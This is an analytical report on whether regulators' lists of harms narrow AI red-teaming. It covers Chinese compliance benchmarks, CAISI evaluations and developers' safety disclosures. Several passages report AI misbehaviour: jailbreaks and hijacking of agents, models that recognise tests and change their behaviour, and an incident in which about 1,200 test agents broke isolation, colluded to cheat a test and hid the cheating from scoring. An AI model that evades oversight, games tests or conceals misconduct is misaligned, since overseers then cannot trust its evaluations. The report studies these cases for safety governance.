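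How testers are paid may matter more than how their instructions are worded. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, a draft by Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), reports two experiments in which some testers earned bonuses for getting a model to produce harassment, while others earned bonuses that also depended on how new the failure was. Paying for novelty pushed testers into new areas but made harassment harder to elicit. A regulator that counts only listed harms offers something like the first kind of bonus. But both groups were looking for harassment, so the result only concerns variety within that one harm.

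### A direct test

None of these studies gave human testers a regulator's list and counted what they found outside it. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning teams to one of three briefs:

1. Test the model for the harms on this list.
2. Find the most serious harms you can.
3. Test for the harms on this list, and look for others.

The list could be the 27 named entries in China's standard, without the catch-alls. Every team would attack the same model for the same number of hours at the same pay. These controls matter because lists and open briefs usually go to different kinds of team. A 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues found no crowd with both open instructions and ample resources. The third brief is realistic. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes some OpenAI campaigns that target known policy violations and others that explore areas the company's policies don't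 clearly cover.

Judges who didn't know which brief a team had received would group the findings into distinct harms and count the unlisted ones. The count would be more informative if the researchers had first trained a known number of unlisted flaws into the model. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a team that found two had found them all or missed many more.

Suppose teams with an open brief find six unlisted harms on average, with a standard deviation of three. The experiment would then need 36 teams for each brief to have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop to an average of four among the teams with only the list.

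If those teams found fewer unlisted harms than the open teams, the list would have narrowed their search. If teams with the third brief did as well as the open teams, a sentence telling people to look further would be enough to prevent that narrowing. If they did worse, the list was probably taking up their time, which the researchers could check by repeating the third brief with extra hours.

Many organisers already write their own lists of harms to test for, so removing the regulator's list would not always leave red teamers with an open brief. The experiment should therefore include a fourth group that works from a list a developer wrote for itself. If the regulator's list and the developer's led to equally narrow searches, the problem would be lists in general, and repealing the rule wouldn't help.

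The same experiment could test whether people stop at a required amount. Half the teams in each group would be allowed to leave on full pay after 1,000 prompts, while the other half would have to stay for the full time. The researchers would count how many teams left at 1,000 prompts and how many unlisted harms the others found after that point.

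## How models tested under China's standard do on other tests

China offers the closest thing to a natural test of the ceiling claim. Its standard has a detailed list of 31 risks, companies file their models under it, and anyone can download many of those models and test them for other harms. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the internet regulator had 663 models on file by December 2025. If the list acts as a ceiling, Chinese models should do well on the listed risks and worse on other harms. On the whole they do, but some American models also do well on the listed risks, and the pattern could also have several other explanations.

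### The listed harms

Cui and colleagues, from Tongji University's schools of computer science and law, tested 20 models, nine of them Chinese, on 2,303 questions in Chinese. They took 2,100 of the questions from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and wrote the other 203, about China's constitution, with the help of legal scholars.

Three language models, one Chinese and two American, independently judged whether each answer complied with the rules and whether it was a refusal, and the majority decided. Legal experts used TC260's 2024 requirements to review a sample of the cases on which the judges disagreed. Another model turned the experts' corrections into notes that the judges later consulted. One failed answer was Kimi K2's guide to finding someone who had misused the user's photograph. The experts objected that it mentioned unauthorised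 databases of personal information and implied that platforms would hand over a user's details on request.

The team compared the judges' verdicts on 249 answers with the majority view of three legal experts, and the two matched 98.8% of the time. The published rates imply that only 22 of those answers broke the rules and the judges caught 21 of them. A single judge working without the experts' corrections caught 13. The experts agreed only moderately with one another (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so some borderline answers have no clear verdict.

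The newer Chinese models did well, with Qwen3 giving compliant answers 98.0% of the time, Kimi K2 96.8% and GLM-4.7 91.6%. But Anthropic's Claude 4.5 had the highest score of the ten models with individually listed rates, at 98.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 95.7%. Five of the eleven non-Chinese models met the compliance threshold. The developers of the non-Chinese models had no obvious reason to train for a Chinese test, so a high score doesn't show that a company trained for it.

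The average gap depends on which models are counted. The five Chinese models among those ten average 89.2% and the five others 88.6%, because two weak Chinese models, DeepSeek-7B and Yi-34B, pull the first figure down. In a separate part of the study, the averages were 97.0% and 88.6%. That part also measured the effect of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to talk a model out of its safety rules:

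| Compliant answers | Chinese models | Non-Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 97.0% | 88.6% |
| With a jailbreak | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| With a stronger jailbreak | 90.6% | 61.4% |

The Chinese models did slightly better with the first jailbreak than without it. The added text was openly hostile to socialist values, which may have triggered the training that the standard encourages. These results are therefore a poor guide to how Chinese models would handle a jailbreak on another subject.

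Chinese models had higher average compliance in all six question categories. The gap was widest on the constitution and "socialist core values" and narrower on commercial violations, where most countries forbid much the same things. If the Chinese rules changed how these models behave, the change is easiest to see in the political categories.

Some of the non-Chinese models' success came from refusing to answer. On the original questions in the jailbreak test, they refused 88.8% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Chinese models. The official assessment also limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions, so a model that refuses too many of them could pass the Tongji test and still fail the official one.

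### Political answers in Chinese and English

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the NIST office that evaluates AI models for the US government. In late 2025 it measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

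CAISI calls this censorship and counts it as a defect, so an answer that follows the party line can raise a model's score at Tongji and lower it at CAISI. The difference between languages is consistent with Moonshot having trained the model just enough to pass a test in Chinese. But the model may also have picked up the party's positions from Chinese text, without Moonshot trying to teach them.

Models from companies under the same standard also differ a lot on political subjects, even though the standard covers these most heavily. When Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and cited United Nations documentation. Alibaba's Qwen, by contrast, "has no memory of Tiananmen Square", according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

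### A benchmark built from the regulator's list

The list has also shaped what independent researchers test. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *CHiSafetyBench* at the telecoms company China Unicom, taking its five areas and 31 categories directly from TC260's requirements. They used it to test ten Chinese models.

The benchmark has 1,567 multiple-choice questions covering all 31 categories and 563 risky questions that a model should refuse. The risky questions cover only discrimination and violations of socialist values, the two groups for which the standard requires the most test questions. The questions on danger to health are all multiple-choice, so a model could pick out the dangerous behaviour from four options and still give a user dangerous advice.

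Zhang and colleagues complained that earlier Chinese benchmarks covered too few kinds of risk, so adopting the official list probably widened their testing. But when companies, regulators and academics all work from the same list, fewer people are left to notice what it omits.

### Harms outside the list

Most published tests of Chinese models on other harms come from CAISI. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulation, these hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

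These results look very different from the Tongji ones, where Chinese models still gave compliant answers 90.6% of the time under the stronger jailbreak. The models and jailbreaks differed, though, and the line between listed and unlisted harm is unclear here. Help with phishing is illegal in China, so a provider could have put questions about it under the standard's catch-all for other prohibited content, but the standard didn't require this.

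CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose internal numbers, or weights, are public so that anyone can run it) when Z.ai released it in June 2026. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks ever worked on it. It also held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models, against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model.

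Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with cyber-attacks depended on the form of the test. It refused most of the 30 single requests that CAISI wrote with a clearly malicious purpose. It never refused during ten longer tasks, each with up to 300 turns, that involved developing working attacks on software. CAISI suggests that the safeguards respond to openly malicious wording. The single requests are also closer to a question bank, since each item is one prompt and one answer. A developer that prepared only for tests of that kind could easily miss a model's failure to refuse during longer tasks.

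Other evaluators found similar weaknesses. The non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. In a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber operations despite its safeguards.

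Chinese organisations test for these harms too. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, monitors models from 15 developers worldwide for risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, in the third quarter of 2025, only 15% of the models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, while 35% refused fewer than a fifth. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks.

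This supports CAISI's view that the best American models are ahead. But Concordia AI also found that the risk of losing control had risen sharply for Grok, an American model family. According to *ChinAI #351*, the Chinese research institute CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 safety assessments, which include tests of coding models. Chinese evaluators, at least, have not limited their testing to the official list.

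The pattern that the ceiling claim predicts is clearest in the grades that outside reviewers gave AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Two of its categories are roughly comparable to listed and unlisted harms:

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
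| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms and worse on risk assessment. China's rules may partly explain the first result. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers commended Chinese companies for safety practices that domestic regulation required, including labelling AI content and reporting incidents. But DeepSeek works under the same standard and got a D- for current harms. The French company Mistral failed risk assessment as badly as the Chinese companies did, so companies can neglect it without being subject to China's standard.

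### Other explanations for the gap

Chinese companies may have less money for safety. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and had to help pay for both developing and testing models. Ren and colleagues, drawing on interviews, also described companies that were trying to catch up and put their limited resources into capability. Such a company might have neglected biology even without a rule, in which case U₀, the number of unlisted harms it would have tested anyway, was already close to zero. This explanation fits Z.ai better than it fits the largest companies. Tencent is not short of money, yet Concordia AI found a steep rise in biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

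Much of the gap could also come from how evaluators test open-weight models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers use. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI had also run DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. Chinese companies may filter dangerous requests in their hosted services, and CAISI notes that tests of those services might give different results.

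The Chinese pass mark applies to unfiltered output, so a provider has to train acceptable behaviour on listed harms into the model itself, but it can handle biology with a filter. If a company did this and protected its own users equally well against both kinds of harm, someone who downloaded the weights without the filter would still find that the model behaved well on listed harms and badly on biology. They might conclude that the company had never looked at biology.

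Testing the weights alone still makes sense if the concern is what a criminal could do with them, since the download includes no filter. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals. But such tests are weak evidence of how widely the developer searched for harms.

Concordia AI's results suggest that open weights explain only part of the difference. Concordia found that open-weight and proprietary models were about equally safe overall, and that open-weight models scored notably lower only in biology. Openness could therefore explain much of the biology gap but less of the others. A full set of separate scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that CAISI included in its DeepSeek evaluation, would help test this.

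Clement Neo, who co-founded the Singapore lab Neo Research, thinks Western companies such as Anthropic have invested heavily in alignment research while Chinese ones have concentrated on capability benchmarks, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. American companies also have regulatory lists of harms to address. The European Code names biological weapons and cyber-attacks as risks, and both appear in the California and New York laws. When an American model refuses a biology question and a Chinese one answers it, both companies may be doing well on the harms listed in their own rules. That would show that lists influence which harms companies work on, but not that either company would have searched more widely without one.

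Chinese priorities have been changing. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe growing concern among Chinese standards experts about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). None of the standard's named risks clearly covers this ability, so the list did not stop Z.ai from looking beyond it at least once. Two weeks isn't long, though, and the company may have been thinking of foreign critics rather than its users.

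Finally, CAISI has a stake in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it assesses what it calls "adversary AI". When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Politics can also affect when results appear. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leadership hesitated.

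An evaluator with a national interest could choose tests that suit its own side without falsifying anything. Still, CAISI reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which a purely partisan office might have left out. British and Chinese evaluators also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. National interest probably affects how CAISI presents its findings more than whether it finds a gap.

Some models recognise tests and change their behaviour, which also complicates every evaluator's work. Neo Research put the rate at 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 60% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 80% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

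### What before-and-after data would add

All of these tests compare Chinese models with foreign ones at one point in time. The companies differ in money, openness, markets and politics as well as in the rules they follow, and a single comparison can't separate these causes. Knowing how large the gap was before the rule helps to separate them.

Suppose Chinese models refused 30% of dangerous biology questions before the standard and 45% afterwards, while foreign models went from 50% to 80%. (These numbers are invented.) An evaluator who tested only the later models would find a gap of 35 percentage points and might blame the standard for all of it. But 20 points of that gap existed already. The comparison that matters is between the two changes:

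(45 − 30) − (80 − 50) = −15

Chinese models improved by 15 points less than foreign ones, so the standard might explain 15 points of the gap. If the Chinese models had reached 60% instead, they would still have ended 20 points behind, but the calculation would give zero because both groups would have improved equally.

Even the 15 points can be attributed to the standard only if Chinese and foreign models would otherwise have improved at the same rate. That is doubtful, because American companies faced growing pressure over biological weapons during the same years. Researchers could partly address this by running the same calculation on several unlisted harms, including some that no country's rules cover.

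The existing evidence hints at change over time. Yi-34B, a Chinese model released before TC260 issued its requirements in February 2024, gave compliant answers to only 73.2% of questions in the Tongji test, far less than newer Chinese models. Cui and colleagues suggest that older models lacked safety measures suited to the Chinese rules. The standard may well have helped, but general progress in training is an equally good explanation, because the best recent American models also give compliant answers at high rates without having to follow the standard.

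Concordia AI found that DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then safer on cyber-attacks, biology and chemistry within about a year. The Chinese list of harms doesn't include these risks and didn't change during that year. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, in May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. If Chinese companies did only what the list requires, one wouldn't expect them to get better at preventing misuse it doesn't name, though the list could still be slowing that improvement.

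Chinese companies have published too few safety results to settle this question. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had one published by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813, although the companies may have tested those models privately.

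Researchers can get around some of this secrecy by using open-weight models, since they can still run those released before February 2024. They could test old and new versions from the same Chinese companies, along with foreign models from the same dates, on one set of questions about listed harms and another about unlisted ones. All the models would run without filters, which would remove one of the main objections to CAISI's comparisons. Newer models are more capable in biology, so their answers can do more damage. Researchers should therefore score how much useful detail an answer contains as well as whether the model refused.

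This study would be fairly cheap, but it would measure how the models behave rather than what the companies tested. To find out whether the standard made companies search less widely, researchers would also need the companies' internal test plans from before and after it.

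## What developers publish under European and American rules

The leading American developers publish much more about their testing than most Chinese companies do, so outsiders can look for signs that their testing has narrowed. If developers treat the European and American rules as the most they need to do, newer reports should concentrate on biological weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and the other harms the rules list, and cover other harms less. No published study seems to have compared the same developers' reports, harm by harm, before and after the European Code and California's SB 53. The closest studies find that published testing is narrow, but much of the narrowing began before the rules applied.

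### Reporting on bias was already falling

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, along with 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. The team scored how well each covered seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance between groups of people
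- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously than developers did.

The decline came too early to attribute to the new rules, though it fits the ceiling claim because none of the seven subjects is among the Code's four named risks or meets the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The team collected the reports between July and October 2025, when the Code was new and SB 53 had not taken effect. Companies may have been preparing for rules they expected, or they may have lost interest in bias. In either case, comparing a report from 2023 with one from 2026 would risk blaming the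 new rules for a decline that had started earlier.

Developers the team interviewed gave low priority to disclosing things that only they could know, such as where their data came from and who moderated it, unless this helped them sell the product or comply with a rule. Listing a subject in a rule would therefore probably get more companies to report on it. It is harder to say whether they would then report less on other subjects. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations on subjects such as biosecurity, so their data can't show whether effort moved from bias to weapons.

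A later paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), counts safety terms for both kinds of harm in the documents that accompany open-weight models. Terms about information security appeared for 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers for 256, and harmful bias for 183. Listed harms were thus mentioned for more models, but many of the safety sections were vague disclaimers, so a mention does not show that a developer tested for that harm. Which terms appeared also depended more on the developer than on a model's popularity or technical features, so a few companies that reuse the same text for dozens of models could account for much of the difference between these counts.

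*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), an earlier study of the risks that developers describe in such documents, found a broad mix, including bias, inaccurate output, harmful content and privacy. About 37% of the risks concerned failures and limitations of the system, mostly a lack of capability or robustness. The two studies used different samples and categories, so comparing their results doesn't establish a trend.

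### Frameworks that developers can revise

In California and New York, a developer's safety framework works as its legal minimum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that existing frameworks concentrate on some risks and give less emphasis to others, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images.

Developers chose that subset largely by themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the first such policy dates from September 2023, when no law required one, and that twelve developers have since published their own. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, which state that major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026).

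OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the European Commission published its Code. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compared the framework with the 24 risk categories in an MIT database. The framework prioritized evaluating three risks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) and left 21 of the 24 categories without priority. The Code names the first two risks and also loss of control, which self-improvement could cause. Where OpenAI's tests match the Code's list, the law may therefore have been based on what the industry already did.

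*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria at a single point in time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. Of the commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker or disappeared. In 64% of cases, the developer's own account of the revision did not disclose that the specific commitment had changed in that direction. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the commitment or its general class counts as disclosure. Developers also left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

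An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, although Anthropic's framework has more versions in the collection than any other developer's. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 decisions one by one. The remaining reliability checks also used AI coders, and no other person coded the documents independently. This is a weakness, but Zhu's review changed only four decisions about whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker.

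These results matter for the ceiling claim because a Californian developer that weakens its framework also weakens its own legal minimum. They don't show that testing contracted towards listed harms, because Zhu sorted commitments by function, such as the method of evaluation or the consequence of a bad result, and not by harm. Competition could also explain much of the retreat. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Neither the Code nor the state laws required these changes.

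Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy. The framework promises to publish a list of changes, with reasons, within thirty days of any material update, which follows California's wording almost exactly. Separating legal promises from voluntary ones might let a company be more ambitious in the voluntary document, since breaking a promise there is less likely to bring a fine, but it might also make that document easier to abandon. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework. Zhu points out that readers can see Anthropic's description of its changes but can't check whether it is accurate.

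### Which harms the newer reports cover

The Future of Life Institute also tabulated which dangerous capabilities developers had tested in their leading models, using documents published by June 3, 2026. The table below sets five developers' results beside OpenAI's priorities of April 2025. The comparison over time is rough because frameworks describe planned tests, while system cards report completed ones. Automated AI research and deception count as listed here only because they could lead to loss of control.

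| Harm | Named in | OpenAI's priorities, April 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark | xAI: Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | EU and states | Priority | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Cyber-attacks | EU and states | Priority | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Automated AI research | EU and states, as loss of control | Priority | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not mentioned |
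| Deception and misalignment | EU and states, as loss of control | Some research | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Manipulation | EU only | Not a priority | Not mentioned | Tested | Tested | Not mentioned | Tested |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covers the three risks the company had already chosen in April 2025, plus deception. The report shows no sign that coverage has narrowed, but the table omits bias, self-harm, emotional dependence, privacy and election information, where narrowing would be easiest to see. A system card could cover those subjects at length without affecting the table.

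The gaps in the last row are a problem for the ceiling claim, because a company can't treat a minimum as a ceiling until it has reached it. The Code lists harmful manipulation, but neither OpenAI's nor Meta's report mentions testing for it. Meta did test social engineering in its cyber evaluations. Mistral, the leading European developer, reported no tests in any of the five rows. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute had already concluded that companies' practices fell short of the Code's standards. The Commission gained its enforcement powers two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so later reports may have fewer gaps.

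Some companies that had covered only part of the list now cover more of it. Google added manipulation and misalignment to its framework, and Meta added provisions on loss of control. Anthropic tested for manipulation even though its own framework did not call for any decision about it.

Testing of a listed harm can also become shallower. In a human uplift trial, people attempt a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which shows how much difference the model makes. The Code lists these trials as an example of a method but doesn't require them. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has reported no randomised uplift trial since GPT-5. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions none either, although an earlier laboratory trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Uplift trials are presumably hard to repeat for every release, and a company may reasonably rely on results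 from a similar model. But a reader who checked only whether each company had tested for biological weapons risks would miss this change.

The Future of Life Institute's grades give little support to the idea that effort has moved to listed harms. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for risk assessment, which covers mostly catastrophic risks, both fell from B to C+. Their grades for current harms rose, from C+ to B- for Anthropic and from C- to C for OpenAI. If the companies had neglected ordinary harms to work on the listed ones, one would expect the opposite. The changes are small, though, and the institute had meanwhile added a reviewer and two indicators of current harms. The current harms category also measures how models behave more than what their developers test.

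One of the institute's reviewers complained that companies used an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities", didn't explain how they chose the risks, and had a focus that was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The reviewer fairly described a narrow search, but OpenAI's three priorities of April 2025 were already just as narrow.

### Unlisted harms that developers report

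Some developers publish tests that no list requires. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) describes an audit of public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the system cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 had sections specifically about child safety and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's reporting had broadened since its DALL·E 3 card, which covered explicit content but not children. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no evaluations of either.

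Child sexual abuse material is not among the Code's four named risks, though the Code gives it as an example to consider, and it is far outside the state definitions. xAI has published no card for its image generator, Grok Imagine. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to generate such material on a large scale and to digitally undress minors in photographs. OpenAI and xAI face the same laws, so the law can't explain why OpenAI reported on this harm and xAI did not. The auditors note that missing documents don't prove a company has no safeguards, but the reported abuse suggests that any safeguards xAI had were inadequate.

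### Wrong answers about voting

Outsiders have also found unlisted harms in released products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a study of seven AI chatbots and search tools, commissioned by the American non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the November 2026 midterm elections. Researchers took questions from Google's most common search suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% contained a mistake that could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

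Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. Such a large spread suggests that companies could do much better than the worst results. The chatbots refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the study through an interface for software developers. The non-profit said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar.

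A chatbot that accidentally gives people a registration deadline that is too late can stop them from voting. This error is not a catastrophic risk under the state laws, and it is not manipulation under the Code because it is accidental. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 included a scenario in which the model helped to run a campaign to suppress votes, which is a closely related harm that is listed. A test of deliberate campaigns wouldn't reveal accidental errors about deadlines.

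By October 2026, every major developer could have known from published tests that chatbots gave unreliable answers about elections. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported in early 2024 that Meta's Llama 2 had wrongly told testers that Californians could vote by text message. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in May that found factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of voting answers in another study were incomplete or outdated.

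Some companies had worked on election information without a rule requiring it. OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to use information on registration, deadlines and polling places from the organisation Democracy Works, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published election policies. The remaining errors suggest an incomplete fix more than a failure to examine the problem.

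NPR's own test supports the same conclusion. It asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, and all five refused at first, which suggests their developers had thought about the risk. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini listed candidates for at least some of the invented voters. OpenAI objected that most people don't use ChatGPT this way. Still, a company that tested only single questions might end up with a chatbot that refuses at first but gives in after a few more prompts.

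Mental health harms are much more serious, and it is equally unclear how far companies had looked for them. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before the users died by suicide. Separate deaths don't fit the state laws' definition of a single incident. But in one case the family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. If that is true, the company knew about the harm, and its failure was not in finding it.

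### When testing itself causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in separate isolated environments, used an unapproved message board and worked together for days on ways to cheat in the test and hide the cheating from the scoring system.

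In this incident, OpenAI failed to contain the agents while testing for hacking ability, which is a listed harm, so the incident doesn't prove that its testing was too narrow. If the rules had listed more harms, OpenAI might have run more tests in the same insecure environment. A rule about isolating test systems would have been more useful than a longer list.

The incident may also be partly due to gaps in testing. Testing whether one agent can exploit a piece of software doesn't show whether hundreds of agents will find one another and cooperate. OpenAI had tested released models for deception and sabotage, but the agents in this incident came from its internal systems. In its July index, which relied on evidence from before the incident, the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI because outsiders finished testing a model only after the company's own staff had been using it widely.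 The problem was when models were tested more than which harms they were tested for, since developers write system cards for models they are about to release.

According to The Decoder, METR said that Anthropic had reported escapes similar to OpenAI's and that its own investigations had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. For METR's inquiry at OpenAI, three people worked on the company's premises for six days in total and concentrated on one week of activity, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

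### Tests that stay private

A harm may have been studied for months and still not appear in a system card. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published. Unpublished tests therefore exist, although METR's concerned agents that deliberately cause harm, a subject close to the listed risk of losing control.

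The law may widen the gap between what companies test and what they publish. California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but not of their tests for bias or self-harm. Suppose a company tested for twenty harms in 2024, including ten that the law now covers, and published all the results. In 2026 it runs the same tests, but its lawyers worry that a plaintiff could use the findings, so it publishes only the ten results that the law requires. Outsiders would see half as many results and might wrongly conclude that the law had narrowed the company's testing.

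Published reports can also make testing look more thorough than it was. The table above lists both Google and xAI as having tested for manipulation. Google ran a study with human participants, simulated long conversations and brought in outside testers to look at radicalisation and harm to democracy. xAI's report uses two benchmarks to cover both manipulation and deception, and one of them measures how readily the model flatters users.

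## Evidence from crash tests, emissions, hiring audits and other regulated testing

Carmakers, paper mills and online shops have had to pass outside tests for much longer than AI developers, and researchers have measured how some of them perform just beyond what the tests cover. Some companies did little more than the test required. Others polluted far less than the law allowed, and cut pollution further when a regulator fined a neighbour. None of these industries closely resembles AI, but their records give some idea of when companies stop at the required minimum.

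### Cars strengthened on one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, rates how well cars protect people in crashes. No law requires a good rating, but carmakers redesign cars to get one. In 2012, IIHS added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side, 25% of the car's width, hits a barrier, as when a car clips a tree or pole. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles to do better on this test, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

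IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests at 40 mph of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good passenger-side rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The passenger-side crash pushed the RAV4's structure as much as 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side crash had, and the door came open.

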